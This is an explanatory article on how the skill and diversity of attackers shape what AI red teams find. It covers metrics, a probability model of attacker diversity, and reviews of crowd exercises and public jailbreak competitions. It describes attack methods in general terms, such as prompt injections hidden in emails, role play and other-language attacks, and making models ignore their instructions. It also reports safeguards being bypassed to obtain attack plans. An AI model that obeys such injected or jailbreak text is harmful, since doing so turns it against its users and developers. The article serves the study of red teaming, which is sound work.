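# How the skill and diversity of attackers shape what an AI red team finds

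## What does an AI red team do, and what counts as a finding?

An AI red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that searches for inputs that make an AI system behave in unwanted ways. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the main ideas of the practice back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The name goes back at least to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the method, and AI developers followed. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test an image generator in early 2022, according to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of Microsoft's AI red team,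 which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024.

Much of the work concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user. Red teams also look for failures that occur without an attack. Microsoft's testers sometimes play an ordinary person, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches a person like that than when it reaches someone who tricked the model into producing it.

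Unlike a red team, a benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, which makes the scores easy to compare. For example, the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a test of whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A red team can adapt each attempt to the model's last reply and can find kinds of harm that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark, but it needs much more human labour. Its results can also become fixed tests. OpenAI turns the results of its red-teaming campaigns into automated tests for later models, and the AI security company Gray Swan uses attacks invented in public competitions in the tests behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of model behaviour.

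### From a goal to a report

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The red team starts with a harm it wants to rule out, which here is a scammer getting the assistant to put a malicious link into a summary. The team then works backwards from that goal to the ways a scammer could achieve it.

Before testing starts, the organisers decide who will test, which version of the system they will get and what instructions they will follow. OpenAI points out that the choice of version changes the results. Testing an early model without its safeguards can reveal what the model can do, but it would not necessarily expose gaps in the safeguards that the developer plans to ship.

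An attempt is one try by one attacker against one target system for one goal. For example, a tester sends the assistant an email containing hidden instructions and asks for a summary. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so testers can conclude little from one attempt. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

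A person or a program must then judge the reply. A break is an attempt that succeeds under the exercise's own rules, so the rules partly determine what there is to find. A team might have to decide, for example, whether it counts as a break if the assistant shows the link but warns the user about it. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise teams to agree on such points before testing starts, and to score what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. This matters in cybersecurity because the same tool can protect a network or break into one. A language model can judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and called in specialists. Human judges also sometimes disagree with each other. Sometimes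 the reply fits no existing policy, and the developer has to decide whether to write a new one.

Finally, the team writes its report and has to decide how many things it has found. Breaks that share a cause or a method count as one weakness, called a vulnerability class. For example, if twenty differently worded emails all succeed because the assistant cannot tell its user's instructions from a stranger's text, the developer has one weakness to fix. The report needs to state its grouping rule, because a team that groups by method and a team that groups by type of harm will get different totals from the same breaks. Outsiders often see little of what a team found. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, only three had specific examples published, and the organisers of just one released the full set of 38,961 attacks.

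### Who does the attacking

An attacker population is a group of attackers of the same kind. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team in their six cases: hand-picked specialists, crowds, and language models used to attack other language models. Later research allows a finer division.

Crowdworkers are people who take on short paid tasks through online platforms. Entrants in open competitions choose to take part, often for money; Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a prize fund of $300,000. Experienced red teamers have practice in breaking AI systems, whatever the subject. Domain specialists know the subject of the harm, such as biology or law, but may never have tried to jailbreak a model. They are useful partly because they can judge the answers, and OpenAI expects this to matter more as models improve, because testers will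 need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Organisers choose other people for the languages they speak, their knowledge of a region's politics, or their life experience. Automated attackers are programs, often language models, that generate attacks in large numbers. In 2024 OpenAI said that these attackers usually lacked variety, and that they tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work.

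The populations overlap, since a virologist may also be an experienced jailbreaker. Some attackers fit none of them. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

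These groups are hard to compare because organisers rarely give them the same conditions. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowds had limited time and focused on areas where the model was easy to break, so harder areas may have gone untested. Specialists had more time and fewer restrictions, and sometimes worked on a model without its safeguards. If specialists find something the crowd missed, the reason may just as well be their extra time as their expertise.

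An attacker's skill is their chance of success on a given goal, and a group's diversity is how much its members differ in what they try and what they notice. Ten copies of the best attacker would be highly skilled but have almost no diversity. A group of beginners from ten countries might rarely succeed, yet still try things the expert would never think of, or recognise an insult in a reply that the expert would read as harmless.

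### One log, three success rates

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, where a "try" can mean an attempt, a goal or a participant. In the invented log below, four testers each make five attempts at each of five goals, for 100 attempts in all. The cells give the number of successful attempts.

| Tester | Fraud | Malware | Private data | Hate speech | Weapons | Breaks in 25 attempts |
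|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate can correctly be given as 10% per attempt, because ten of the 100 attempts succeeded; 60% per goal, because testers reached three of the five goals; or 75% per participant, because three of the four testers succeeded at least once.

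Two further measures describe the spread of the findings. Coverage is the share of a stated set of harms, goals or vulnerability classes in which the red team found at least one break. For the five goals it is 60%, the same as the success rate per goal. Redundancy is the share of breaks that repeat a vulnerability class already found. Suppose the team groups its breaks by method. If all of Ana's and Ben's breaks came from having the model play a role, and all of Chloe's came from writing in another language, the ten breaks fall into two classes. Eight of them are repeats, so redundancy is 80%.

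The gaps are just as wide in real logs. For its November 2026 competition, Gray Swan lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. It also lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 (26%) had at least one break. Gray Swan uses its own definition of "attempt", counting every message from a user as one.

The success rate per goal also rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. One method had scored 89% and the other 31%, but the higher score in effect counted any success among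 392 responses per goal, while the lower one was based on a single response. They then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller version of the model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, although some requests, such as one for tips on dating apps, were hardly harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. These percentages don't describe current models, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose replies vary.

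Judging errors can distort the comparison further. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's replies. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

A red team can avoid the choice of unit by reporting a price. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A price is easier to grasp than a percentage, but it too depends on the attacker, since a more skilled one would presumably pay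 less.

### What a list of findings describes

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence the outcome, including which risks the exercise covers at all. So can the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. They also warn that a red team's failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. The report is a review of existing research, and for the effect of composition and instructions they cite a single study from 2024 and do not say how large the effect is.

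Residual vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a system that no attacker in the exercise found. In the invented log, all 20 attempts on private data and all 20 on weapons failed. We can't tell from the log whether the system is strong in those areas or these four people tried the wrong things.

A single break proves that the system can do the unwanted thing. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The full list of findings, however, can change with the team even when the system stays the same. Without Chloe, the success rate per attempt in the log would rise from 10% to 12%, but coverage would fall to 40% and the list would contain one weakness instead of two. Without Ana, the most skilled of the four, the success rate would drop to 4%, but the list would still contain both weaknesses. The list may therefore describe the system and its attackers together,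 rather than the system alone. If so, a short list may come from a safe system or from a narrow team, so a developer has to ask who was searching to know which.

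## Why might a varied group find what a single strong attacker misses?

In the invented log, Chloe succeeded in only one of her 25 attempts, but she found a weakness that nobody else did. A simple probability model can explain how and when a weak attacker adds more to a team than a second strong one would.

Let *p_ij* be the chance that attacker *i* finds vulnerability *j* during an exercise. The attacker's miss rate for that vulnerability is then 1 − *p_ij*. If the attackers work independently, multiplying their miss rates gives the chance that all of them miss it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them finds it. Adding up these chances gives the number of vulnerabilities the team can expect to find:

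expected number found = Σ_j [1 − Π_i (1 − *p_ij*)]

Here Π_i means "multiply over all attackers" and Σ_j means "add up over all vulnerabilities".

### Ten vulnerabilities and two kinds of attacker

Suppose a system has ten vulnerabilities. An expert has an 80% chance of finding each of six of them but never finds the other four, perhaps because they only appear in a language the expert doesn't speak. A novice has a 30% chance of finding each of the ten. The table gives the average number that different teams find.

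| Team | Among the expert's six | Among the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4.80 | 0 | 4.80 |
| One novice | 1.80 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Two experts | 5.76 | 0 | 5.76 |
| Two novices | 3.06 | 2.04 | 5.10 |
| An expert and a novice | 5.16 | 1.20 | 6.36 |
| Three novices | 3.94 | 2.63 | 6.57 |

The expert is the better attacker, but an expert and a novice together find more than two experts. The first expert misses an average of 5.2 vulnerabilities, which include 1.2 of the six these experts can find and all of the other four. A second expert finds 80% of the 1.2, adding 0.96, while a novice finds 30% of all 5.2, adding 1.56. A second attacker's value depends on their chance of finding what the first one missed, and their average over all ten vulnerabilities can be a poor guide to that. A team of these experts will never find more than six vulnerabilities, however many the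 organisers hire, while three novices already average more than six.

A real red team doesn't know how many vulnerabilities there are or any of these chances, so it has to estimate what it missed from what it found. The model is still useful for working out which facts about the attackers matter.

### Why attackers who never meet can miss the same things

The two experts in the example work separately, but they tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. Each expert has a 52% chance of missing a vulnerability picked at random. If their misses were independent, both would miss it 27% of the time (0.52 × 0.52), and the pair would find 7.3 of the ten on average. In fact, both miss it 42% of the time. If one expert misses a vulnerability, it is probably one of the four, so the chance that the other expert also misses it rises from 52% to 82%.

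The general rule for two attackers A and B is:

chance that both miss = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates

The covariance is positive if the vulnerabilities that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A and B work independently, so the chance that both miss a given vulnerability is A's miss rate for it times B's. Averaging these products over all the vulnerabilities gives the left-hand side. The equation follows because the covariance is defined as this average minus the product of the two attackers' average miss rates.

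When both attackers are of the same kind, the covariance is the variance of one set of miss rates, which can't be negative. It is zero only if every vulnerability is equally hard to find. For the two experts it is 15 percentage points, the gap between 27% and 42%. For the novice, every vulnerability is equally hard to find, so the novice's covariance with any other attacker is zero.

The idea comes from research on software reliability. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written programs fail independently of each other only if the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on an input is the same for practically every input. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual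 modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and showed that this makes several versions less likely to fail at once.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is close to what a red team does. They proved that if two methods do equally well when each is used twice, using each of them once is better than using either twice. This is because, for any fault, the product of two different miss rates is smaller than the average of their squares. A mixed pair therefore never does worse than the weaker method used twice, although it can do worse than the stronger method used twice.

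Strong attackers may also resemble each other more than weak ones do. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* notes that in group problem-solving, the best search strategies for a task tend to be similar unless the problem is very irregular. A team of top performers can therefore have a large positive covariance even if nobody chose its members to be alike. The size of that covariance has to be measured for each team because theory can't settle it.

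### Checkers and testers on the railway

Littlewood and colleagues used measurements from an earlier experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program, copied from faults they had seen at real contractors. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 tested the program by running it. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would survive two searches.

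| Faults still missed after two searches | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the second program, the two methods complemented each other. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 78% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. The covariance was negative, so the mixed pair did better than it would have if their misses had been unrelated. On the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than pairs using the same method. Although testers were the weaker group on both programs, a checker would have done better to bring in a tester than a second checker.

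These are calculations from individual results, and no pair actually searched together. The experiment also covered only 16 faults, and either method could in principle detect all of them. The expert in the example, however, can never find four of the vulnerabilities, and variety might matter more where such blind spots exist.

The best combination also depends on which faults are there. Testers were much better than checkers at finding faults in code that handled train routes over sections of track, and a quarter of the planted faults were of this type. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if half the faults in a new program were of this type, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. The matched pair would do slightly better, even though the covariance was still negative. This is a problem for anyone putting together a red team, because they have to choose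 the attackers before they know what kinds of weakness the system has.

### Bug bounties and the case for newcomers

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in an organisation's software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. The number of bugs found rose in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers tended to uncover about 2.1 times as many bugs.

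Individual researchers, however, soon struggled to find more. On the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to the data, the chance of a researcher making a tenth find in one programme is about 1.4% of the chance of a first. Across all programmes the figure is about 9%, so researchers did better by moving between programmes. Maillart and colleagues concluded that each person finds what their particular mix of skills and habits of mind allows, then struggles. They advised organisations to focus on recruiting people who had not yet searched the software, rather than on keeping those who had already done well.

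The p_ij model would lead to the same advice, but there is another possible explanation for the data. Researchers may stop finding things because they leave for better pay elsewhere, even if they could have found more by staying. Maillart and colleagues saw signs of this. In their simplest statistical model, each newly launched programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports a month at every existing one.

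The figure of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, so it doesn't establish what would happen if one organisation doubled its crowd. If a system has a fixed set of vulnerabilities and all the attackers come from the same pool, each extra attacker should on average add fewer new finds than the one before, because more of what they find is already known. Doubling the attackers should then less than double the finds. A power above 1 suggests that the large programmes differed from the small ones in some other way, for instance by having more software to search or by paying better. Maillart and colleagues suggest that researchers also attract other researchers. The steep fall in each person's finds is a better reason to bring in newcomers.

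### When a second expert is the better choice

Attackers who add variety also need some skill. In the example, adding the novice to the first expert works better than adding a second expert only if the novice's chance of finding each vulnerability is above about 18%. If that chance is 10%, the expert and the novice find 5.32 vulnerabilities on average, while two experts find 5.76.

The pair's total also depends on which vulnerabilities the novice can find. A different novice might find each of the expert's six vulnerabilities half the time and never find the other four. This novice also averages 3.0 alone, but the pair averages only 5.4. A third novice, who finds each of the other four 75% of the time and nothing else, again averages 3.0 alone but raises the pair's average to 7.8. All three novices would rank the same by average number of finds.

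The mixed pair also beats two experts only if the expert has almost no chance of finding the four hard vulnerabilities. If that chance were 10% for each, the mixed pair would find 6.64 vulnerabilities on average and two experts would find 6.52. At 15%, two experts would find more, with 6.87 against 6.78. An expert with an 80% chance of finding each of the ten vulnerabilities would average 8.0 alone, 8.6 with the original novice and 9.6 with a second such expert. It would take five novices working together to beat this expert working alone. An attacker who is much stronger on every kind of vulnerability can therefore outperform a varied team, and the organisers would do better to hire another one if they can.

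The formula also assumes that the attackers search independently. If the novice only repeats what the expert has already tried, the pair may find no more than the expert's 4.8. People who have all learned from the same guide could have the same problem without ever meeting. Sharing can sometimes help, though. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare people who worked separately with people who each built on the previous person's solution. The better arrangement depended on the complexity of the problem and on an aspect of the individuals' skill. Each group in that study had to produce one good solution, whereas a red team wants many different finds, so independence probably matters more to a red team.

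Finally, the expected number found gives every vulnerability equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be very good at finding small faults and poor at finding the ones that cause most failures. If the novice's extra finds are trivial and the second expert's are dangerous, the organisers should prefer the second expert. They could account for this by multiplying each vulnerability's term in the formula by the harm it might do.

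### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a much stronger claim for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They reported that a team picked at random from a varied population of capable problem-solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". People have since cited the result in arguments about university admissions, hiring and democracy.

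Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which problem-solvers try to get as high as possible on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height. Each problem-solver has three step lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5. It looks that many points ahead, moves if the new point is higher, and stops when none of its three steps leads upwards. In a team, the next member carries on from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the position. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, using teams of nine and heights from 1 to 100. Randomly chosen teams reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best individuals, and won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

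Hong and Page also offered a theorem. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that it is false as stated because it needs the condition that no two answers are equally good. With that condition added, she argued, it is trivial. Suppose there are six kinds of problem-solver and an unlimited supply of copies of each. Fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, and the theorem assumes that all the kinds together always find the best answer. The best fifty out of 10,000 picked at random will almost certainly be copies of the single best kind, which the theorem assumes sometimes fails, and copies add nothing to each other. So the theorem compares a team that has every kind, including the best, with a team that has only the best kind.

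Thompson also objected to the simulation. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and these teams did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, and has little to do with diversity.

According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the missing condition is easy to supply, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues answered the point about randomness with their own experiment. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose members together had as many different step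 lengths as possible, these teams clearly beat the random ones. This is good evidence that variety, in the sense of having more different things to try, explained the advantage in the simulation.

The theorem has held up less well. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions behind it, including the unlimited supply of identical copies, and uses assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic to prove a theorem with the opposite conclusion. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of the simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably establish whether or when it does. Mayo-Wilson, commenting on the debate, draws a modest lesson from Hong and Page, that picking the best individuals doesn't automatically produce the best team.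 The example of the expert and the novice supports that lesson without any of the disputed assumptions.

Tests with people have had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes two experiments that Krause and colleagues ran with the same participants. The prediction that diversity can beat ability held up when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem.

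The most useful part of the dispute for red teams may be a weakness that Grim and colleagues found in the original simulation. Because the heights were completely random, a problem-solver that did well on one ring was no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the "best" individuals were just the luckiest. Grim and colleagues then made neighbouring points more alike, so that success on one ring predicted success on another. Once the rings were smooth enough, teams of the best individuals narrowly outscored the random teams (0.760 against 0.756 in one case, on a scale with a maximum of 1). The random teams regained the lead when the population had a wider range of step lengths to draw on.

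An organiser who recruits attackers for their record against earlier AI models assumes that their skill will carry over to the new one. That is probably a safe assumption if the new model has similar weaknesses, but otherwise the organiser may have hired people whose skills happened to suit the earlier models.

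## What do crowds and open competitions find?

An organiser who can't predict which attackers will suit a new model can let many people try. Some hire crowdworkers, and others hold a public event or competition that almost anyone can enter. These exercises have produced some of the largest public collections of attacks, but the pay, scoring and judging strongly influence what people try.

### Anthropic's crowd of 324

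The full set of 38,961 attacks that Feffer and colleagues mention came from the AI company Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 people in the United States produced it. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. It recruited the other 17 on the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $20 an hour.

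Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say offensive or harmful things. The instructions suggested some topics but left the choice to the worker. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By their own ratings, the workers succeeded about 35% of the time.

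Anthropic randomly assigned the workers to 12 assistants, which combined three sizes of language model with four approaches to safety, and didn't tell them which one they were attacking. This made it less likely that an assistant would look weak just because the best attackers chose it. Ganguli and colleagues found that assistants trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three kinds showed no clear trend. Assistants that generated 16 replies and offered only the two least harmful were the hardest to attack, though often because those replies were evasive. These models are long out of date, but the attacks still show how a paid crowd spends its time.

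About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. Workers could do as many sets of conversations as they liked, so these numbers measure persistence rather than skill. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how harmful a reply each worker could typically provoke, adjusting for the assistant, the platform and the harmfulness of what the worker was trying to get. Skill varied widely, with some workers clearly better than average and others clearly worse. The differences between the assistants remained after this adjustment.

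### What the workers tried

Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks on two of the assistants, assigning each one up to two of 20 topics. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers also often chose "other", so the list of topics left out a good deal of what the crowd tried.

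Among the five common topics, attacks that sought unethical but non-violent behaviour succeeded relatively often. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that these attacks may be subtler than the rest.

The rare topics are weak evidence of where the assistants were strong. Anthropic had encouraged workers to avoid subjects they would find upsetting, which protected them but may have kept them away from some of the worst harms.

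Pay also influenced the attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned more per hour if they finished their conversations faster, and some of them turned to fill-in-the-blank attacks, sending the same request repeatedly with a few words changed. The dataset counts each version as a separate attack, though they may all test the same weakness. Ganguli and colleagues considered such attacks low in quality, but they made sense for workers paid by the task.

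### Did the attacks succeed?

Three reviewers also rated the success of each attack in the sample. Ganguli and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating.

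If every rater called 35% of attacks successful, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time. They would disagree on almost one attack in four, so a different judge would produce a noticeably different list of breaks.

### What nobody tried

Ganguli and colleagues documented two gaps in the data. The models were trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that tried to elicit harmful code. Anthropic's staff also found in informal testing that role-play attacks worked on one of the assistants, but the released data contained no such attacks.

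The crowd may have missed code attacks because the instructions asked workers to make the assistant *say* bad things. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code but wanted to leave room for creativity. They also thought more specialists might have tried code attacks. Code may have been a blind spot for the whole crowd, like the expert's four vulnerabilities in the earlier example, in which case hiring more similar workers would hardly have helped. The role-play gap is harder to explain as a blind spot, since role play needs no special knowledge. But the staff knew the systems well, so their success isn't a fair standard for judging the crowd.

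The founding dataset of crowd red teaming can't be used to test whether demographic diversity changes what a crowd finds. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't connect workers' survey answers to their attacks. Of the 115 workers who answered the survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25.

### Five public exercises

Later exercises opened the search to volunteers and prize hunters. The table compares five of them.

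| Exercise | Entrants | Attempts | Breaks | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | About 600,000 prompts | 7.7% of practice prompts, 83.2% of final entries | $37,500 in prizes |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | Graphics cards for the top three |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 written reports | $7,400 paid in bounties | $50 or $500 per accepted report |
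| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 | Not reported | Not reported | Top scorers could join a second exercise |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 in prizes |

The rows don't allow a ranking, because an "attempt" was a single prompt in one exercise and a carefully argued report in another.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an online contest with ten challenges. Entrants from more than 50 countries had to make a model ignore its instructions and produce a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution. Only 7.7% of prompts in the practice area succeeded, because people were exploring there, compared with 83.2% of final entries, which were mostly prompts that people already knew would work.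 The practice prompts were anonymous, so we can't tell from them how unevenly successes were spread among the entrants.

DEF CON is an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that entrants at the 2023 event had 50 minutes with a model that the organisers assigned at random. They could choose among 21 challenges. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations about extracting a credit card number but only 191 about models that overcorrect for bias against minorities. The challenges also varied in seriousness, and one only asked entrants to get the model to do a sum wrong.

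Entrants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the graders accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported a success rate of 15.5% of all conversations. If the graders had accepted every submission, the rate would have been 37%, close to the 35% that Anthropic's crowdworkers reported for themselves. The tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but attackers may well be too generous when they grade their own work.

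The average entrant had 1.2 accepted submissions, while the top three had 21, 19 and 18. But KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* describes an entrant who held first place for a while despite never having used AI before. The organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists role play, which was missing from Anthropic's data, among the most successful strategies. According to the same summary, some of the eight models had little safety training while others had extra safeguards, which makes it hard to separate the attackers' skill from the weakness of their targets.

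The 2024 event was much stricter. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, entrants had to show that a single model departed from its published documentation and that the failure was statistically likely to recur. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that the judges sent back most of the 200 reports at the first stage, usually because they contained one example of a known problem. One security engineer earned $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out in rewards.

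Also in 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 457 entrants tried to produce as many violations as possible from three models: harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person.

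### A million attempts and a ceiling

Gray Swan ran a far larger competition, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in March and April 2025. Entrants tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 specific ways. The models acted as agents, using simulated tools to do things such as look up medical records or make purchases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that entrants got every model to break its rules in all 44 ways. Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

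The paper's overall success rate is 12.7%. Dividing the breaks by the chats listed by Gray Swan (2025) gives only 3.5%, so the two sources evidently count tries differently. According to NIST, a later competition with over 400 entrants targeted 13 newer models, and people broke all of them.

Gray Swan's leaderboard shows most clearly how unevenly breaks can be spread among entrants. The top ten, about 0.5% of them, found 8,955 breaks, or about 14% of all breaks if the leaderboard and the overall total count them in the same way. These ten also won 31% of the prize money.

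The top five each had 924 breaks. Each person could score only one break per combination of model and behaviour, and there were at most 968 combinations (22 × 44). Each of the five therefore broke at least 95% of them, and the tie suggests they had run out of new ones to break. If the targets had been harder, or different methods had counted separately, the leaders might have pulled much further ahead of the rest or of each other.

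### What the rewards encouraged

The same five people won very different amounts, from $3,659 to $9,262, because Gray Swan also paid for other things. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how it divided the money:

| Reward | Prize money |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most breaks, with ties decided by speed | $86,000 |
| An equal share for each break | $45,000 |
| Being first to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours | $25,800 |
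| Finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses | $10,000 |
| A first successful break by a newcomer | $5,000 |

Most of the prize money rewarded people for quickly breaking many combinations of model and behaviour. Someone who had broken a model on one behaviour gained no leaderboard points for finding a second method, even though a developer might want to know about both. The rule also steered people towards harder targets, since they had less reason to return to a model they had already broken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models, received 118,905 chats, while Llama 3.3 70B, the least robust, received 76,228. The success rate therefore partly reflects which models the scoring encouraged people to attack.

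Prizes for being first can make entrants rush. An entrant in an earlier Gray Swan contest recalled on a personal website that everyone hurried to break as many models as possible, often on unfamiliar topics. Such prizes may suit a developer who wants to know quickly whether a safeguard fails at all, but they give entrants little reason to spend a week on an unusual idea.

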